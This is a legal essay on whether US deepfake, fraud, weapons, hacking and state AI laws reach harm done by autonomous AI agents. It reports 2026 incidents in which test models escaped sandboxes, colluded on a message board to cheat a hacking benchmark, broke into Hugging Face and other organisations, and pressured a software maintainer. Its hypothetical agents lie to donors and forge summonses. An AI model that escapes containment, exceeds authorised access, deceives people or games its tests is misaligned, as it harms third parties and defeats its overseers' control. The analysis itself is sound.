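# Why laws against the misuse of AI do not clearly cover harm from AI systems that act on their own

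## The argument and the terms it uses

Lawyers do not agree on who has broken which law when an AI system does something that would be a crime for a person, and no person ordered it. Most statutes on AI harm cover the simpler case of a person using AI to wrong someone else, such as a student who makes a sexual deepfake of a classmate or a fraudster who clones a daughter's voice to get money out of her parents. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions itself, such as running code or sending messages. It can cause harm that its makers and users neither wanted nor knew about, and laws written for people who misuse AI do not clearly cover such harm.

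In 2015 the law lecturers Jeffrey Wale and David Yuratich asked in the World Economic Forum's *What happens if intelligent machines commit crimes?* how anyone could demonstrate the intentions of a non-human. In July 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, disclosed that models it was testing had broken into the servers of another AI company, Hugging Face. Tucker (2026), in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, reports that former Justice Department lawyers disagree about whether prosecutors could bring a case over such an event.

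### How a statute assigns responsibility

A criminal statute defines an offence by its elements, the facts that a prosecutor must prove to convict someone. These include a person, an act that the statute prohibits, and usually a mental state (mens rea), meaning what the accused intended, knew or disregarded. Many offences also require a result, and often a victim who suffers it.

The Congressional Research Service's *Mental States in Criminal Law* (2026) illustrates mental states with the example of a patron's glass that falls from a rooftop restaurant and injures a passer-by. What the patron was thinking determines whether their handling of the glass was a crime and, if so, how serious.

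- *Intent.* The patron throws the glass at a fan of the other team, hoping to hit that fan.
- *Knowledge.* The patron drops the glass onto a crowd, practically certain that it will hit someone, though hitting someone is not the aim.
- *Recklessness.* The patron sets the glass on the ledge, sees a substantial and unjustified risk that somebody will knock it onto the people below, and leaves it there anyway. Somebody knocks it off.
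- *Negligence.* The patron sets the glass on the ledge and never thinks of the danger, though a reasonable person would have.
- *Strict liability.* The patron's state of mind is irrelevant. If a city made it an offence to let any object fall from a roof, a careful patron whose glass slipped would be guilty too. Real offences of this kind mostly concern dangerous things such as explosives and toxic substances.

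The reckless patron and the negligent one do the same thing and cause the same harm. They differ only in whether they were aware of the risk, so a case about a company's AI system may depend on what its engineers wrote to one another beforehand.

These definitions follow the *Model Penal Code*, a model statute that the American Law Institute produced in 1962 and that many states have adopted in part. Federal law has no uniform definitions, although federal courts often consult the Code. When a statute does not specify a mental state, recklessness is enough under the Code. As Foster (2021) explains in *Mens Rea*, federal courts instead presume that Congress meant to require some guilty mind, typically at least knowledge of the facts that make the conduct wrong. They make an exception for "public welfare" offences, which are regulatory crimes that may require no mental state.

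Recklessness matters most for AI, and it covers more than the everyday word suggests. Justice Elena Kagan wrote in *Borden v. United States* (2021), a Supreme Court case about sentences for gun offenders, that the risk "need not come anywhere close to a likelihood". A motorist who speeds through a crowded area can be reckless even if the odds of hitting anyone are well under half. Justice Brett Kavanaugh (2021), who dissented on the sentencing question, relied on the same definition and thought the line between knowledge and recklessness was thin. A company that knows its agent might break into someone's network could therefore be reckless even if it thinks the chance is small. The Code also requires that ignoring the risk be a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would behave, given the purpose of the activity. A defence lawyer would point out that testing a model for dangerous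 skills has a good purpose.

Two more of the Code's definitions create difficulty. A "person" can be a human being or, where relevant, a corporation, and an "act" is a bodily movement. An AI agent is neither a person nor capable of an act in that sense, so a court has to look for a human being or a company behind it. The Code also rules out guilt for a pure failure to act unless the law imposes a duty to act. So although a company that starts an agent has acted, it commits no crime merely by failing to monitor the agent unless some law requires it to.

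### Criminal, civil and regulatory law

The same glass could lead to three kinds of legal proceeding. One is a criminal case, in which the government prosecutes the patron because crimes, according to EBSCO's *Criminal law*, injure the community as well as the individual. The prosecutor must prove every element of the crime beyond reasonable doubt, and the penalty can be prison.

In a civil case, the injured passer-by sues for money under the law of torts, or civil wrongs. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil, a law professor, gives the examples of a punch in the face, a keyed car and medical malpractice. The claimant has to show only that a wrong more likely than not caused the loss. Ordinary negligence is usually enough, whereas a crime under the Code requires a gross departure from normal care. But a civil case still requires a claimant who has lost something.

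Regulatory law can impose preventive duties, which apply before any harm occurs. If the building code requires a guard rail, an inspector can fine a restaurant for not having one even if nobody has been hurt. The inspector must prove that the restaurant breached the duty, but usually does not have to prove harm or anyone's state of mind. For AI, a preventive duty might be to test, to report, or to keep the power to shut a system down. A few AI laws contain such duties, including California's SB 53, though KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in.

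### Misuse, loss of control and accident

Misuse is harm caused by a person who deliberately uses an AI system to do wrong. Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts outside what its developer and user intended, in a way they cannot promptly stop or correct. The developer is the company that trains the model.

Criminologists make a similar distinction. *A Criminology of Machines* (Campedelli, 2025) adopts Hayward and Maas's classification of crimes with AI, crimes against AI (such as corrupting a system's training data) and crimes by AI. Misuse falls under crimes with AI. Loss of control overlaps with crimes by AI, but that category also includes pricing programs that gradually begin to collude with one another, even though their owners could switch them off at any time.

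Loss of control is also narrower than misalignment. In *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026), Peter Wallich, a policy expert formerly at the UK's AI Security Institute, describes misalignment as a model choosing actions that its user does not intend or desire. An agent that starts deleting the wrong files is misaligned in this sense, but if the user notices and stops it, the user has not lost control.

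Loss of control also differs from a plain accident. Andreas Matthias, then at the University of Kassel, gives the example of a technician on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars, with a 20-minute signal delay, and loses it down a hole in a sandstorm. Nobody is to blame, and society bears the loss. In an accident like this, the machine fails or conditions are too difficult for it. In loss of control, the system may be working very well but pursue its goal through harmful steps that would be crimes if a person took them.

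In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias argues that nobody can fairly be held responsible for what a learning machine does, because its maker and operator cannot in principle predict its behaviour. He calls this a responsibility gap. The argument is stronger for particular acts than for risks. In a footnote about an elevator that learns, Matthias concedes that the manufacturer might still be responsible for selling it without proper warning of the dangers. Similarly, a laboratory might be unable to foresee which server its model would attack but still know that it could attack one.

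"Loss of control" describes what the system did and leaves open whether the people around it were reckless, careless or blameless. Some commentators distrust similar phrases for this reason. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, denies that the lesson of the Hugging Face breach is that AI "went rogue", and blames self-serving hype for steering regulators towards the wrong fixes.

### Four test cases

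Four hypothetical cases cover most of the relevant situations. In the *directed scam*, a fraudster tells an AI agent to phone pensioners, pose as their bank and talk them into transferring their savings. The agent does all the talking, but the plan and the intent are the fraudster's. This is misuse, and it shows how existing law works in the kind of case it was written for.

In the *careless deployment*, a small company gives an agent the password to the company's email account and the lawful job of collecting overdue invoices. Nobody checks on it. The agent finds that customers pay faster when they receive a forged court summons, and sends several hundred.

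In the *test escape*, a developer is testing a new model's skills in a sealed computing environment. The model finds a way onto the internet and, unasked, breaks into another company's servers because something stored there would improve its score. The operator is whoever runs an agent and gives it its task, so here the developer is also the operator.

Finally, the *ownerless system* is a model that runs on rented or hijacked computers. Nobody controls it, perhaps because it copied itself there or because the person who started it has died. It steals from strangers to pay for its computing. It has no operator to arrest or sue, and its developer may have had no part in putting it there.

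### The argument, and where it is open to attack

The claim that existing law does not cover loss of control can be set out in five steps.

1. Laws against misuse require a person with a guilty mental state.
2. In loss of control, no person has that mental state.
3. No legal rule supplies it from elsewhere, by treating the AI system's conduct as a person's own.
4. Civil law needs an injured claimant.
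5. So harm of this kind, or the danger of it, falls under no offence or duty unless a statute adds one.

The criminal-law half of the argument has respectable academic support. Abbott and Sarch (2019), in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, argue that criminal law falls short when an AI system causes certain harms and nobody can identify a human criminal behind them. But all five steps of the argument are disputed.

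Step 1 is plausible for fraud but false for strict-liability offences. Whether it holds more generally depends on what "guilty" includes. If the word covers only intent or knowledge, the step fails for many ordinary crimes, since most American states punish reckless assault and reckless homicide. If it also covers recklessness, the step is mostly true, but the argument then depends on step 2, which may be false because somebody at the company may well have noticed the risk.

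Kiran Raj, a former Justice Department official, told Tucker that it would be "a pretty big stretch" to say the companies had intended the 2026 break-ins. Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, compared such a company to a tiger owner who leaves the cage unlocked, not wanting an attack but knowing one could happen. These views hardly conflict, since Raj is speaking of intent and Nelson of a known danger. In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) say a prosecutor could call it reckless to have a highly capable model exploit software flaws with its safeguards off and a link to the outside world. They also advise companies to defend themselves by documenting each decision to relax a safeguard. Such a record can show that the company took care, but it also proves that the company saw the risk.

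Step 3 concerns attribution, the legal rules that treat one party's act or knowledge as another's. The best-known rule makes employers liable for wrongs their employees commit at work. eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* quotes Weil as saying that OpenAI would have been liable if a human employee had broken into Hugging Face. But a model is not an employee, and the Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* points out that the rule applies only when the employee has committed a tort. Another rule makes people liable for setting their dogs on someone, but *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* notes that it applies only if the owner intended the attack.

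Scholars have proposed different ways to close this gap. Ayres and Balkin (2024) would judge AI agents, and the people and companies that use them, by objective standards such as negligence or strict liability, because the agents do not have intentions. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) propose a new legal fiction called Operational Agency. Both proposals concern what the law should become, but they are some evidence for step 3 because both sets of scholars thought a change was necessary.

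Hardly anyone denies that step 4 describes suits for damages accurately, but people disagree about how much it excludes. A company whose servers a model has broken into is an injured claimant, and the main US federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, lets victims sue for damage or loss. The step matters more when a model's escape from a test ends before anyone is hurt, or when the loss is spread so thinly over thousands of people that none of them would bother to sue. When a system has no owner, there are plenty of claimants but perhaps no defendant.

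Step 5 therefore claims more than the other four steps support. They leave room for an injured claimant to win an ordinary negligence suit, and they do not mention regulators, who may be able to act without proving a guilty mind or finding a victim. The conclusion is much better supported for danger that has not yet hurt anyone than for harm with a victim. Law firms have taken different views. Clyde & Co's *When AI Becomes the Threat Actor* (2026) expects legal responsibility to stay with the organisations that develop, deploy or control the systems. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* discusses Britain's 1990 computer misuse statute and sees a potential gap over whether it should be an offence to negligently or recklessly release a system that can cause real-world cyber harm.

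## What deepfake, fraud and weapons laws require

Step 1 of the argument, that laws against misuse require a person with a guilty mental state, depends on a few words in each statute. Those words apply to particular elements of the offense, so one statute can require knowledge of one fact but only carelessness about another.

This section uses two of the test cases: the directed scam, in which a fraudster orders an agent to cheat pensioners, and the test escape, in which a model under test breaks into another company's servers without being told to. Some laws would fail to apply to the test escape simply because a break-in involves no deepfake or nerve gas. For those laws, the facts need to be changed so that the model does the kind of act the law is about.

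### Deepfakes

The U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) is the federal law against sexual deepfakes. It covers authentic intimate images and "digital forgeries", which are made with AI or other software and which a reasonable person could not tell from real images. The Act contains a criminal offence and a separate duty on websites.

The offence applies to "any person" who uses an online service to "knowingly publish" such an image of an "identifiable individual". If the image is a forgery of an adult, the prosecutor must also prove that the adult did not consent to publication and had not voluntarily exposed in public what the image shows, and that the image is not a matter of public concern. The prosecutor must also prove that the publisher intended to cause harm or that the publication caused it. The maximum sentence is two years. For images of minors, the maximum is three years, and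 the publisher must have intended to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child or to arouse someone sexually.

When the victim is an adult, the TAKE IT DOWN Act does not require malice. Someone who posts a forgery as a joke is guilty if it harms the person in it. For authentic images, it is enough that the publisher "reasonably should have known" that the person expected privacy, which is a negligence standard. But the publisher must publish the image knowingly, a word the Act does not define. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), it typically requires actual awareness of the nature of the material, although courts have sometimes considered evidence of "willful blindness", or deliberately avoiding finding out.

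Suppose the fraudster in the directed scam has the agent threaten to publish a sexual deepfake of a pensioner unless she pays. The Act also makes it a crime to intentionally threaten to publish a forgery in order to extort someone, punishable by up to 18 months in prison when the victim is an adult. The fraudster has committed that crime, even though the agent wrote the message.

Suppose the servers in the test escape hold an employee's private nude photographs, and the model copies them to a public image board. The employee is identifiable and is harmed. But the offence requires a person to "knowingly publish" the images. The model is not a person, and the developer's engineers did not know it was publishing anything, so neither meets that requirement.

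Since 19 May 2026, the Act has required websites and apps that mainly host their users' content to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request, and to make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection regulator, enforces this duty. It applies no matter who posted the image or why, even if there was no wrongdoer, so the employee could get the photographs removed from the image board.

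This is a narrow exception to step 1. The 48 hours begin only when the person in the image, or someone acting for them, sends a signed request that identifies the image and states a good-faith belief that it is not consensual. An employee who has not discovered the photographs cannot send one. The duty also falls on the platform, so the developer does not have to do anything about a model that may still be copying photographs to other places. The Act is also unclear about deepfakes. Its criminal part deals with intimate depictions and forgeries separately, while its removal part mentions only intimate depictions. The Congressional Research Service notes that a court could therefore decide that platforms need not remove deepfakes. The better argument is probably that they must, since the Act defines a forgery as a kind of intimate depiction.

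### Fraud

Wire fraud is the broad federal offence that covers scams by phone or over the internet. The U.S. Code's *§1343. Fraud by wire, radio, or television* (2011) applies to whoever, "having devised or intending to devise any scheme or artifice to defraud", sends a wire communication, or causes one to be sent, in order to carry it out. The maximum sentence is normally 20 years. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Criminal Resource Manual 941* cites a court's summary in which the defendant must have acted "voluntarily and intentionally". The Ninth Circuit's *15.35 Wire Fraud (18 U.S.C. § 1343)*, a model instruction for juries in California and other western states, divides the offence into four elements:

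1. The defendant knowingly devised or took part in a scheme to obtain money or property by false statements.
2. The statements were material, meaning that they could influence a person to part with money or property.
3. The defendant intended to "deceive and cheat".
4. The defendant used an interstate or foreign wire communication, or caused someone to use one, for an essential part of the scheme.

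In *United States v. Miller* (2020), the Ninth Circuit rejected the older wording of the third element, "deceive or cheat", and held that the defendant must intend both to mislead the victim and to take money or property by doing so. The victim need not have lost anything, and the prosecutor does not have to prove that anyone relied on the lie.

The directed scam satisfies all four elements. In the test escape, the model might have deceived someone, for example by logging in with another person's password, but nobody at the developer devised a scheme to cheat anyone, so the case fails on the first and third elements. Foreseeability is enough only for the fourth element, where the defendant need only have been able to foresee that the scheme would involve some wire communication.

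Congress has also considered a fraud offence written for AI. The *AI Fraud Accountability Act of 2026* (S. 3982 in the Senate and H.R. 7786 in the House) would punish anyone who uses a realistic computer-made voice or video to "falsely pose" as somebody "with intent to defraud a person" of money or another thing of value. The maximum sentence would be three years. As of 3 August 2026, the bill had been introduced but had not advanced, according to Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026). The bill also covers imitations of imaginary people, so a prosecutor would not need to find a person whose voice had been stolen, but would still need to show that the fraudster meant to cheat somebody. A separate civil prohibition, which the FTC would enforce, uses the same words about intent, so the FTC would face the same obstacle as a prosecutor in the case of the test escape.

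Other bills in Steptoe's tracker mostly follow this pattern. The DEFIANCE Act, which the Senate passed in January 2026, would let victims sue people over sexual forgeries only if those people acted "knowingly". The Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act would cover fake media about candidates that someone distributes with intent to influence an election or solicit funds.

A rival scam bill in the U.S. Congress prohibits copying a person's voice or image "with the intent to defraud". The clause before that one prohibits deceptive commercial practices that impersonate a government or a business, and it does not mention intent. In the careless deployment, where an unsupervised agent sends customers forged court summonses, a regulator could argue under the earlier clause that the company had impersonated a government, without proving that anyone at the company knew. The company would reply that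 the agent had done the impersonating. The dispute would then be about attribution, which is step 3.

### A worked example: the agent that lies to donors

A food bank gives an AI agent its list of 4,000 past donors and tells it to raise as much money as it legally can by the end of December. Nobody reads the emails it sends. The agent tries several versions, measures the response to each, and settles on one promising that a local businessman will double every gift. There is no such businessman. Six hundred people give an average of $40, for a total of $24,000.

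Under the wire fraud statute, the promise is material because it could lead people to give, and the agent's measurements suggest that it did. The emails are wire communications, some crossed state lines, and the food bank could foresee that an agent with a mailing list would send them. But nobody at the food bank devised the false story or knew about it, and nobody meant to deceive or cheat the donors. The director was careless not to read a single email, but even gross carelessness does not meet the statute's requirement of intent.

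The fraud case would be much stronger if a human fundraiser had knowingly written the same email. Using the money to feed people would probably not be a defense. In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court held that someone who tricks a person into handing over money can be guilty of fraud without seeking to leave the victim worse off overall.

Suppose the director instead reads the email on 10 December, realises that the businessman does not exist, and lets the campaign continue. A prosecutor could argue that the director joined the fraud that day, because the Ninth Circuit's instruction covers people who participate in a scheme as well as those who devise it. If a bookkeeper had warned the director that the email looked odd, and the director had deliberately not opened it, the prosecutor would argue willful blindness. This creates a bad incentive, because a director who never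 checks the agent's work is safer from a fraud charge than one who checks it and is slow to act.

The proposed AI Fraud Accountability Act would not change the result, even if the agent also left voicemails in the voice of an invented hungry mother. The bill covers imaginary people, but it requires that someone intend the voice "to be taken as genuine" and intend to defraud the listener, and nobody at the food bank intended either.

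Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* reaches the same conclusion about a struggling hospital whose billing agent, told to maximise receipts and obey the law, starts putting inflated codes on invoices to the government. Health care fraud requires a person to act "knowingly and willfully", and the people at the hospital were negligent at worst. The article predicts that jurors will in time get used to AI agents and may then be willing to find that people like these acted "knowingly". That seems doubtful for wire fraud, because jurors who know a lot about agents might more readily believe that a director suspected something, but they would still have to find an intent to cheat.

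*The Threat of AI Crimes Are Under Appreciated*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, describes a user who tells an agent to "make me lots of money". The agent then commits crimes such as insider trading, and the essay concludes that the user is not liable. A commenter objected that the user would almost certainly face civil liability, and that criminal law sometimes covers the stronger forms of negligence. Both objections are fair in general, but the wire fraud statute does not cover even the stronger forms of negligence.

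### Weapons

The weapons laws come closest to covering a danger before it hurts anyone. Section 175 of title 18 of the U.S. Code includes two offences that don't require a victim. The first applies to anyone who "knowingly" develops, acquires or possesses a biological agent or toxin "for use as a weapon", and carries a maximum sentence of life. The second applies to anyone who knowingly possesses such material in a type or quantity that no peaceful purpose reasonably justifies, and carries a maximum of ten years.

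The law on chemical weapons also depends on a person's mental state. Section 229 of title 18 of the U.S. Code makes it unlawful "for any person knowingly" to develop, acquire, possess or use a chemical weapon. The definition of "chemical weapon" in the U.S. Code's *§6701. Definitions* (2024) also excludes toxic chemicals "intended for a purpose not prohibited", as long as their type and quantity fit that purpose. The same drum of chemicals can therefore be a weapon or a factory's supplies, depending partly on what its owner intends to do with it.

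A criminal who tells an agent to order a toxin for an attack has knowingly tried to acquire a weapon, just as the fraudster in the directed scam has devised a fraud. Suppose instead that the model in the test escape, while working on a chemistry problem, orders the ingredients of a nerve agent and has them sent to a rented laboratory. No person has knowingly acquired anything. If the parcel goes to the developer's office, and an engineer opens it, understands what it is and keeps it with no peaceful purpose, that engineer may be guilty from then on because, as with the food bank, the law applies once a person knows.

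Section 229 also punishes anyone who knowingly assists or induces "any person" to break it, but a model is not a person, so a developer does not break this provision by giving the model the means to order chemicals. The Attorney General can sue for a civil penalty of up to $100,000 per violation, under the lower civil standard of proof, but must still prove knowledge because the penalty applies only to violations of section 229.

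Section 2332a of title 18 of the U.S. Code is the best candidate for a counterexample to step 1, but it is a weak one. It applies to "a person who, without lawful authority, uses" a weapon of mass destruction against "any person or property" in the United States, if there is a link to interstate commerce. The offense does not mention a mental state, but federal courts usually presume that a crime requires a guilty mind, and they are very unlikely to drop that presumption when the sentence can be life imprisonment or death. Some of the section's definitions also refer to purpose. For example, a toxic weapon is one "designed or intended" to kill or seriously injure. And if the escaped model released the chemical by itself, no person would have used it.

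### The Texas act

Texas regulates both the companies that build and run AI systems and the people who misuse them. Governor Greg Abbott signed the *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* in June 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. According to IAPP's *Governor signs Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, Texas was the fourth state to pass an AI law covering many sectors.

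The Texas Act's main prohibitions cover deliberate conduct, although concern about unintended harm was part of the reason for the law. A Texas Legislature analysis of the bill records testimony that unchecked AI systems "may inadvertently" compromise privacy, perpetuate bias or make bad decisions. The Act bans developing or deploying a system that "intentionally aims to incite or encourage" a person to commit suicide, harm someone else or commit a crime. It also bans developing or deploying one "with the intent to unlawfully discriminate", and evidence that a system has worse effects on one group is not enough by itself to prove that intent. The bans on infringing constitutional rights, and on systems that make child sexual abuse material or unlawful deepfakes, require "sole intent", so a developer with any other purpose could argue that they do not apply.

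The test escape does not meet the intent requirement. It also falls outside the ban on encouraging crime, which concerns systems that push a person into crime, because the model commits the break-in itself and encourages nobody. The Attorney General of Texas, who has almost exclusive power to enforce the Act, cannot collect a civil penalty over a system that the company has not deployed. A company is also not liable if it discovers the violation through its own testing. The bans do not cover the directed scam either, because an agent that talks pensioners into transferring their savings encourages them to do something foolish but lawful. The Act also protects the company that supplied the AI when another person uses it in a prohibited way.

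Some parts of the Act do not depend on intent. Government agencies and, in most cases, health care providers must tell consumers when they are dealing with an AI system. After a complaint, the Attorney General can also demand a description of a system's safeguards and of how the company monitors it after deployment. These descriptions could reveal useful facts about an agent that had misbehaved. But the complaint must allege a violation of the Act, which in most cases requires an intent that nobody had if the agent acted on its own.

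### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026, about five weeks before OpenAI's models escaped from their test environment, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409. Section 4 directs the Attorney General to prioritise prosecutions of "anyone who utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer without authorization" and of people who use AI during such access to further another crime (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026). It lists the federal statutes on identity fraud, wire fraud and hacking (the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act).

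The order creates no offence, but it affects which cases prosecutors take up first. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that this task has no due date. The fraudster in the directed scam commits wire fraud, but section 4 does not apply if the agent only makes phone calls and nobody breaks into a computer.

The test escape does involve illegal access to a computer, and the developer was certainly using AI. But the phrase "utilizes AI to" most naturally describes someone whose purpose is the break-in. Forkast's *Who Is the Defendant When an AI Agent Acts Autonomously* makes a similar criticism, that the order treats agents as tools that humans wield. Cohen and colleagues read the order together with the July break-ins and warn that firms that test agents with reduced safeguards may face criminal and civil exposure that did not exist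 a few months earlier. The order may well make an investigation more likely, but a president cannot change the elements of a crime by executive order, so a prosecutor would have to prove exactly what the law required before June.

### Why legislators require intent

The drafters were responding to harms that people were already suffering, and in those cases there was usually someone to blame. Sen. Blunt Rochester's office says in *Senators Blunt Rochester and Sheehy Introduce AI Fraud Accountability Act* (2026) that the bill aims to protect Americans from AI scams and hold fraudsters accountable. The office of Rep. Buchanan, the bill's House sponsor, adds that the technology has many legitimate uses. Without its intent requirement, the bill could make it a crime for a film studio to recreate an actor's voice. The bill as written has support from both Microsoft and AARP, which represents older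 Americans, according to WGMD's *Senators Blunt Rochester and Sheehy Introduce AI Fraud Accountability Act*.

Free speech gives lawmakers a legal reason, as well as a political one, to require proof of what a person knew or intended. The highest courts of six states have upheld laws against publishing intimate images without consent, most of them under the strictest constitutional test. The Congressional Research Service lists rigorous mental-state requirements among the features that the Take It Down Act shares with those laws. A version of the Act that punished people for images they did not know they had published would be much easier to challenge. Congress had a similar concern about research when it passed the biological weapons law in 1990, and added that it did not intend to restrain peaceful science. A laboratory that keeps a dangerous pathogen to make a vaccine depends on that law's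 purpose test to stay legal.

These are strong reasons to require intent before sending someone to prison. They are weaker reasons to require it when the law imposes a duty to take a practical step and the penalty for failure is a regulator's fine. The removal duty in the Take It Down Act is one example. Another is the SCAM Act, a bill in Steptoe's tracker that would make online platforms responsible for fraudulent advertisements that they accepted payment for and did not take reasonable steps to prevent. A similar rule could apply to developers whether or not anyone intended harm. It would also have drawbacks. Critics of the removal duty argue that platforms will take down lawful images and that the user who posted them has no way to challenge a good-faith removal.

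For the test escape, with the facts changed where a law covers only images or weapons, the results are:

| Law | Mental state | Victim or target | Result for the test escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take It Down Act, offence | "knowingly publish" | An "identifiable individual" | Fails: no person knew of the publication |
| Take It Down Act, removal duty | None | The person in the image, who must send a request | Applies to the platform, not to the developer |
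| Wire fraud, § 1343 | Knowing scheme; intent to "deceive and cheat" | Someone the lie could influence; no loss needed | Fails: nobody devised a scheme or meant to cheat |
| AI Fraud Accountability Act (bill) | "with intent to defraud" | "a person" | Fails: no intent, under the criminal or the civil part |
| Biological weapons, § 175 | "knowingly"; "for use as a weapon" | None needed | Fails until a person knows of the material |
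| Chemical weapons, § 229 | "knowingly"; purpose is part of the definition | None needed | Fails until a person knows of the material |
| Weapons of mass destruction, § 2332a | No word; courts would presume one | "any person or property" | Fails: no "person" used the weapon |
| Texas act, main bans | "intentionally aims"; "intent"; "sole intent" | Depends on the ban | Fails: no intent; no civil penalty before deployment |
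| Executive Order 14409, section 4 | "utilizes AI to"; otherwise that of the statute charged | That of the statute charged | May attract prosecutors; changes no element |

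## Hacking law and the AI agents that broke into other organisations in 2026

Step 2 of the argument is that in a loss of control no person has the guilty mental state that the offence requires. The 2026 break-ins test this fairly directly, because the companies published accounts of what their models did, and OpenAI's account includes dates that show what staff knew. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) also contains an offence that mentions recklessness, so it might seem that a prosecutor need not find anyone who wanted a break-in.

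### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never intended to release could hack. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents were working on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop its models from doing such work, because it wanted to see their full ability. It meant to keep the test environment off the public internet, but the agents got out. Nobody had told them to attack an outside company, but they inferred that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets, might hold solutions to their exercises.

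Between 10 and 13 July the agents used Hugging Face users' login credentials, ran their own commands on 41 of the server processes that handle Hugging Face's data sets, and gained administrator-level control over part of its infrastructure. They downloaded four private code repositories and copied private data, storing some of it in public places. They also used a customer's account at a second company, which OpenAI does not name, and computing space that a customer rented from the cloud provider Modal.

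Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events from the intrusion, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, a safety group, then spent six days at OpenAI studying how the agents had behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a hack that the agents coordinated over several days on an unapproved message board. According to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), about 1,200 agents used the board to help one another cheat on the test, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

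For a prosecutor, the people at OpenAI matter more than the agents. The company gives these dates:

- *26 May.* Agents in training reached the internet when they should not have. At around the same time an internal team noticed some of this forbidden access, and saw an agent using a message board.
- *27 June.* A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity inside the research network. Responders traced it to agents taking the ExploitGym test, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.
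- *5 July.* Responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal server. They took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July.
- *16 July.* Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer worried about its own data.
- *19 to 21 July.* A new alert led OpenAI to investigate. On 20 July it connected its agents with the intrusion and told Hugging Face, and on 21 July it told the public.

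These dates help OpenAI in one respect. The break-in had been over for a week before anyone at the company connected it with OpenAI's models, so nobody there watched it happen and let it continue, unlike the food bank's director with the false email. The warnings of 27 June and 5 July also concerned OpenAI's own network, where the company may let its agents act freely.

The observation of 26 May is more damaging, because unwanted internet access was the danger that led to the July break-in. OpenAI writes that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not see how significant the agents' messages were, and that with hindsight some signals could have triggered an earlier response. It also concludes that the system-level guardrails in its products would have detected the activity as unsafe. This is decent evidence that some staff had noticed a risk and that the company had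 precautions it could have used, but it is not evidence that anyone wanted or expected an attack on Hugging Face.

### The other break-ins

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reviewed the records of its hacking tests and announced within days that its models had entered the production systems of three outside organisations. Cohen and colleagues report that two of the three had not noticed. Anthropic blamed a "misconfiguration" that left some test environments connected to the internet, although the models' instructions said they had no internet access. Some instructions also described everything around the models as a simulation, according to Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026), so a model that came across a real company's server had reason to think it was part of the exercise.

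Tucker reports that Meta gave a similar explanation when one of its models reached the internet during testing and hacked another company, and that Google later made a comparable disclosure. OECD's *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (2026), a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents, traces unauthorised access by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta models to a badly configured test environment that Irregular, an Israeli start-up, was managing. A contractor that runs a test may also be an operator, and the relevant knowledge may be split between two companies.

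The two Australian cases arose outside hacking tests, in tasks that required no hacking skill, so a company cannot assume that only hacking tests carry the risk of a break-in. On 18 June an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines entered a government portal for Medicare statistics, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* (2026). OpenAI says the models were looking up answers to questions about Australia during an internal evaluation. They obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that they had reached patient records. The company discovered the breach in August and told Australian officials on 10 September. ABC News' *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia* (2026) reports that on 1 October the company told officials about a second case, in which a model had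 obtained unpublished fire statistics from a New South Wales parks service.

OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) admits that the company's models accessed the websites "in ways they were not authorised to". OpenAI thereby largely concedes one element of a hacking offence, lack of authorisation, but does not address what any person intended. Nolan's *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (2026) describes a milder case, which OpenAI also did not disclose for weeks, in which agents used a wiki as a message board. If the wiki lets anyone edit its pages, writing on them was probably not unauthorised access.

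The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reports in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) that in July, during a test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says that no harm resulted. Its own staff ran the test, with internet access on and the safeguards against hacking off, so the operator was a public body and the developer was a different organisation. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, OpenAI has said that the incidents involving the institute and Irregular were separate from the Hugging Face one.

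### What the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires

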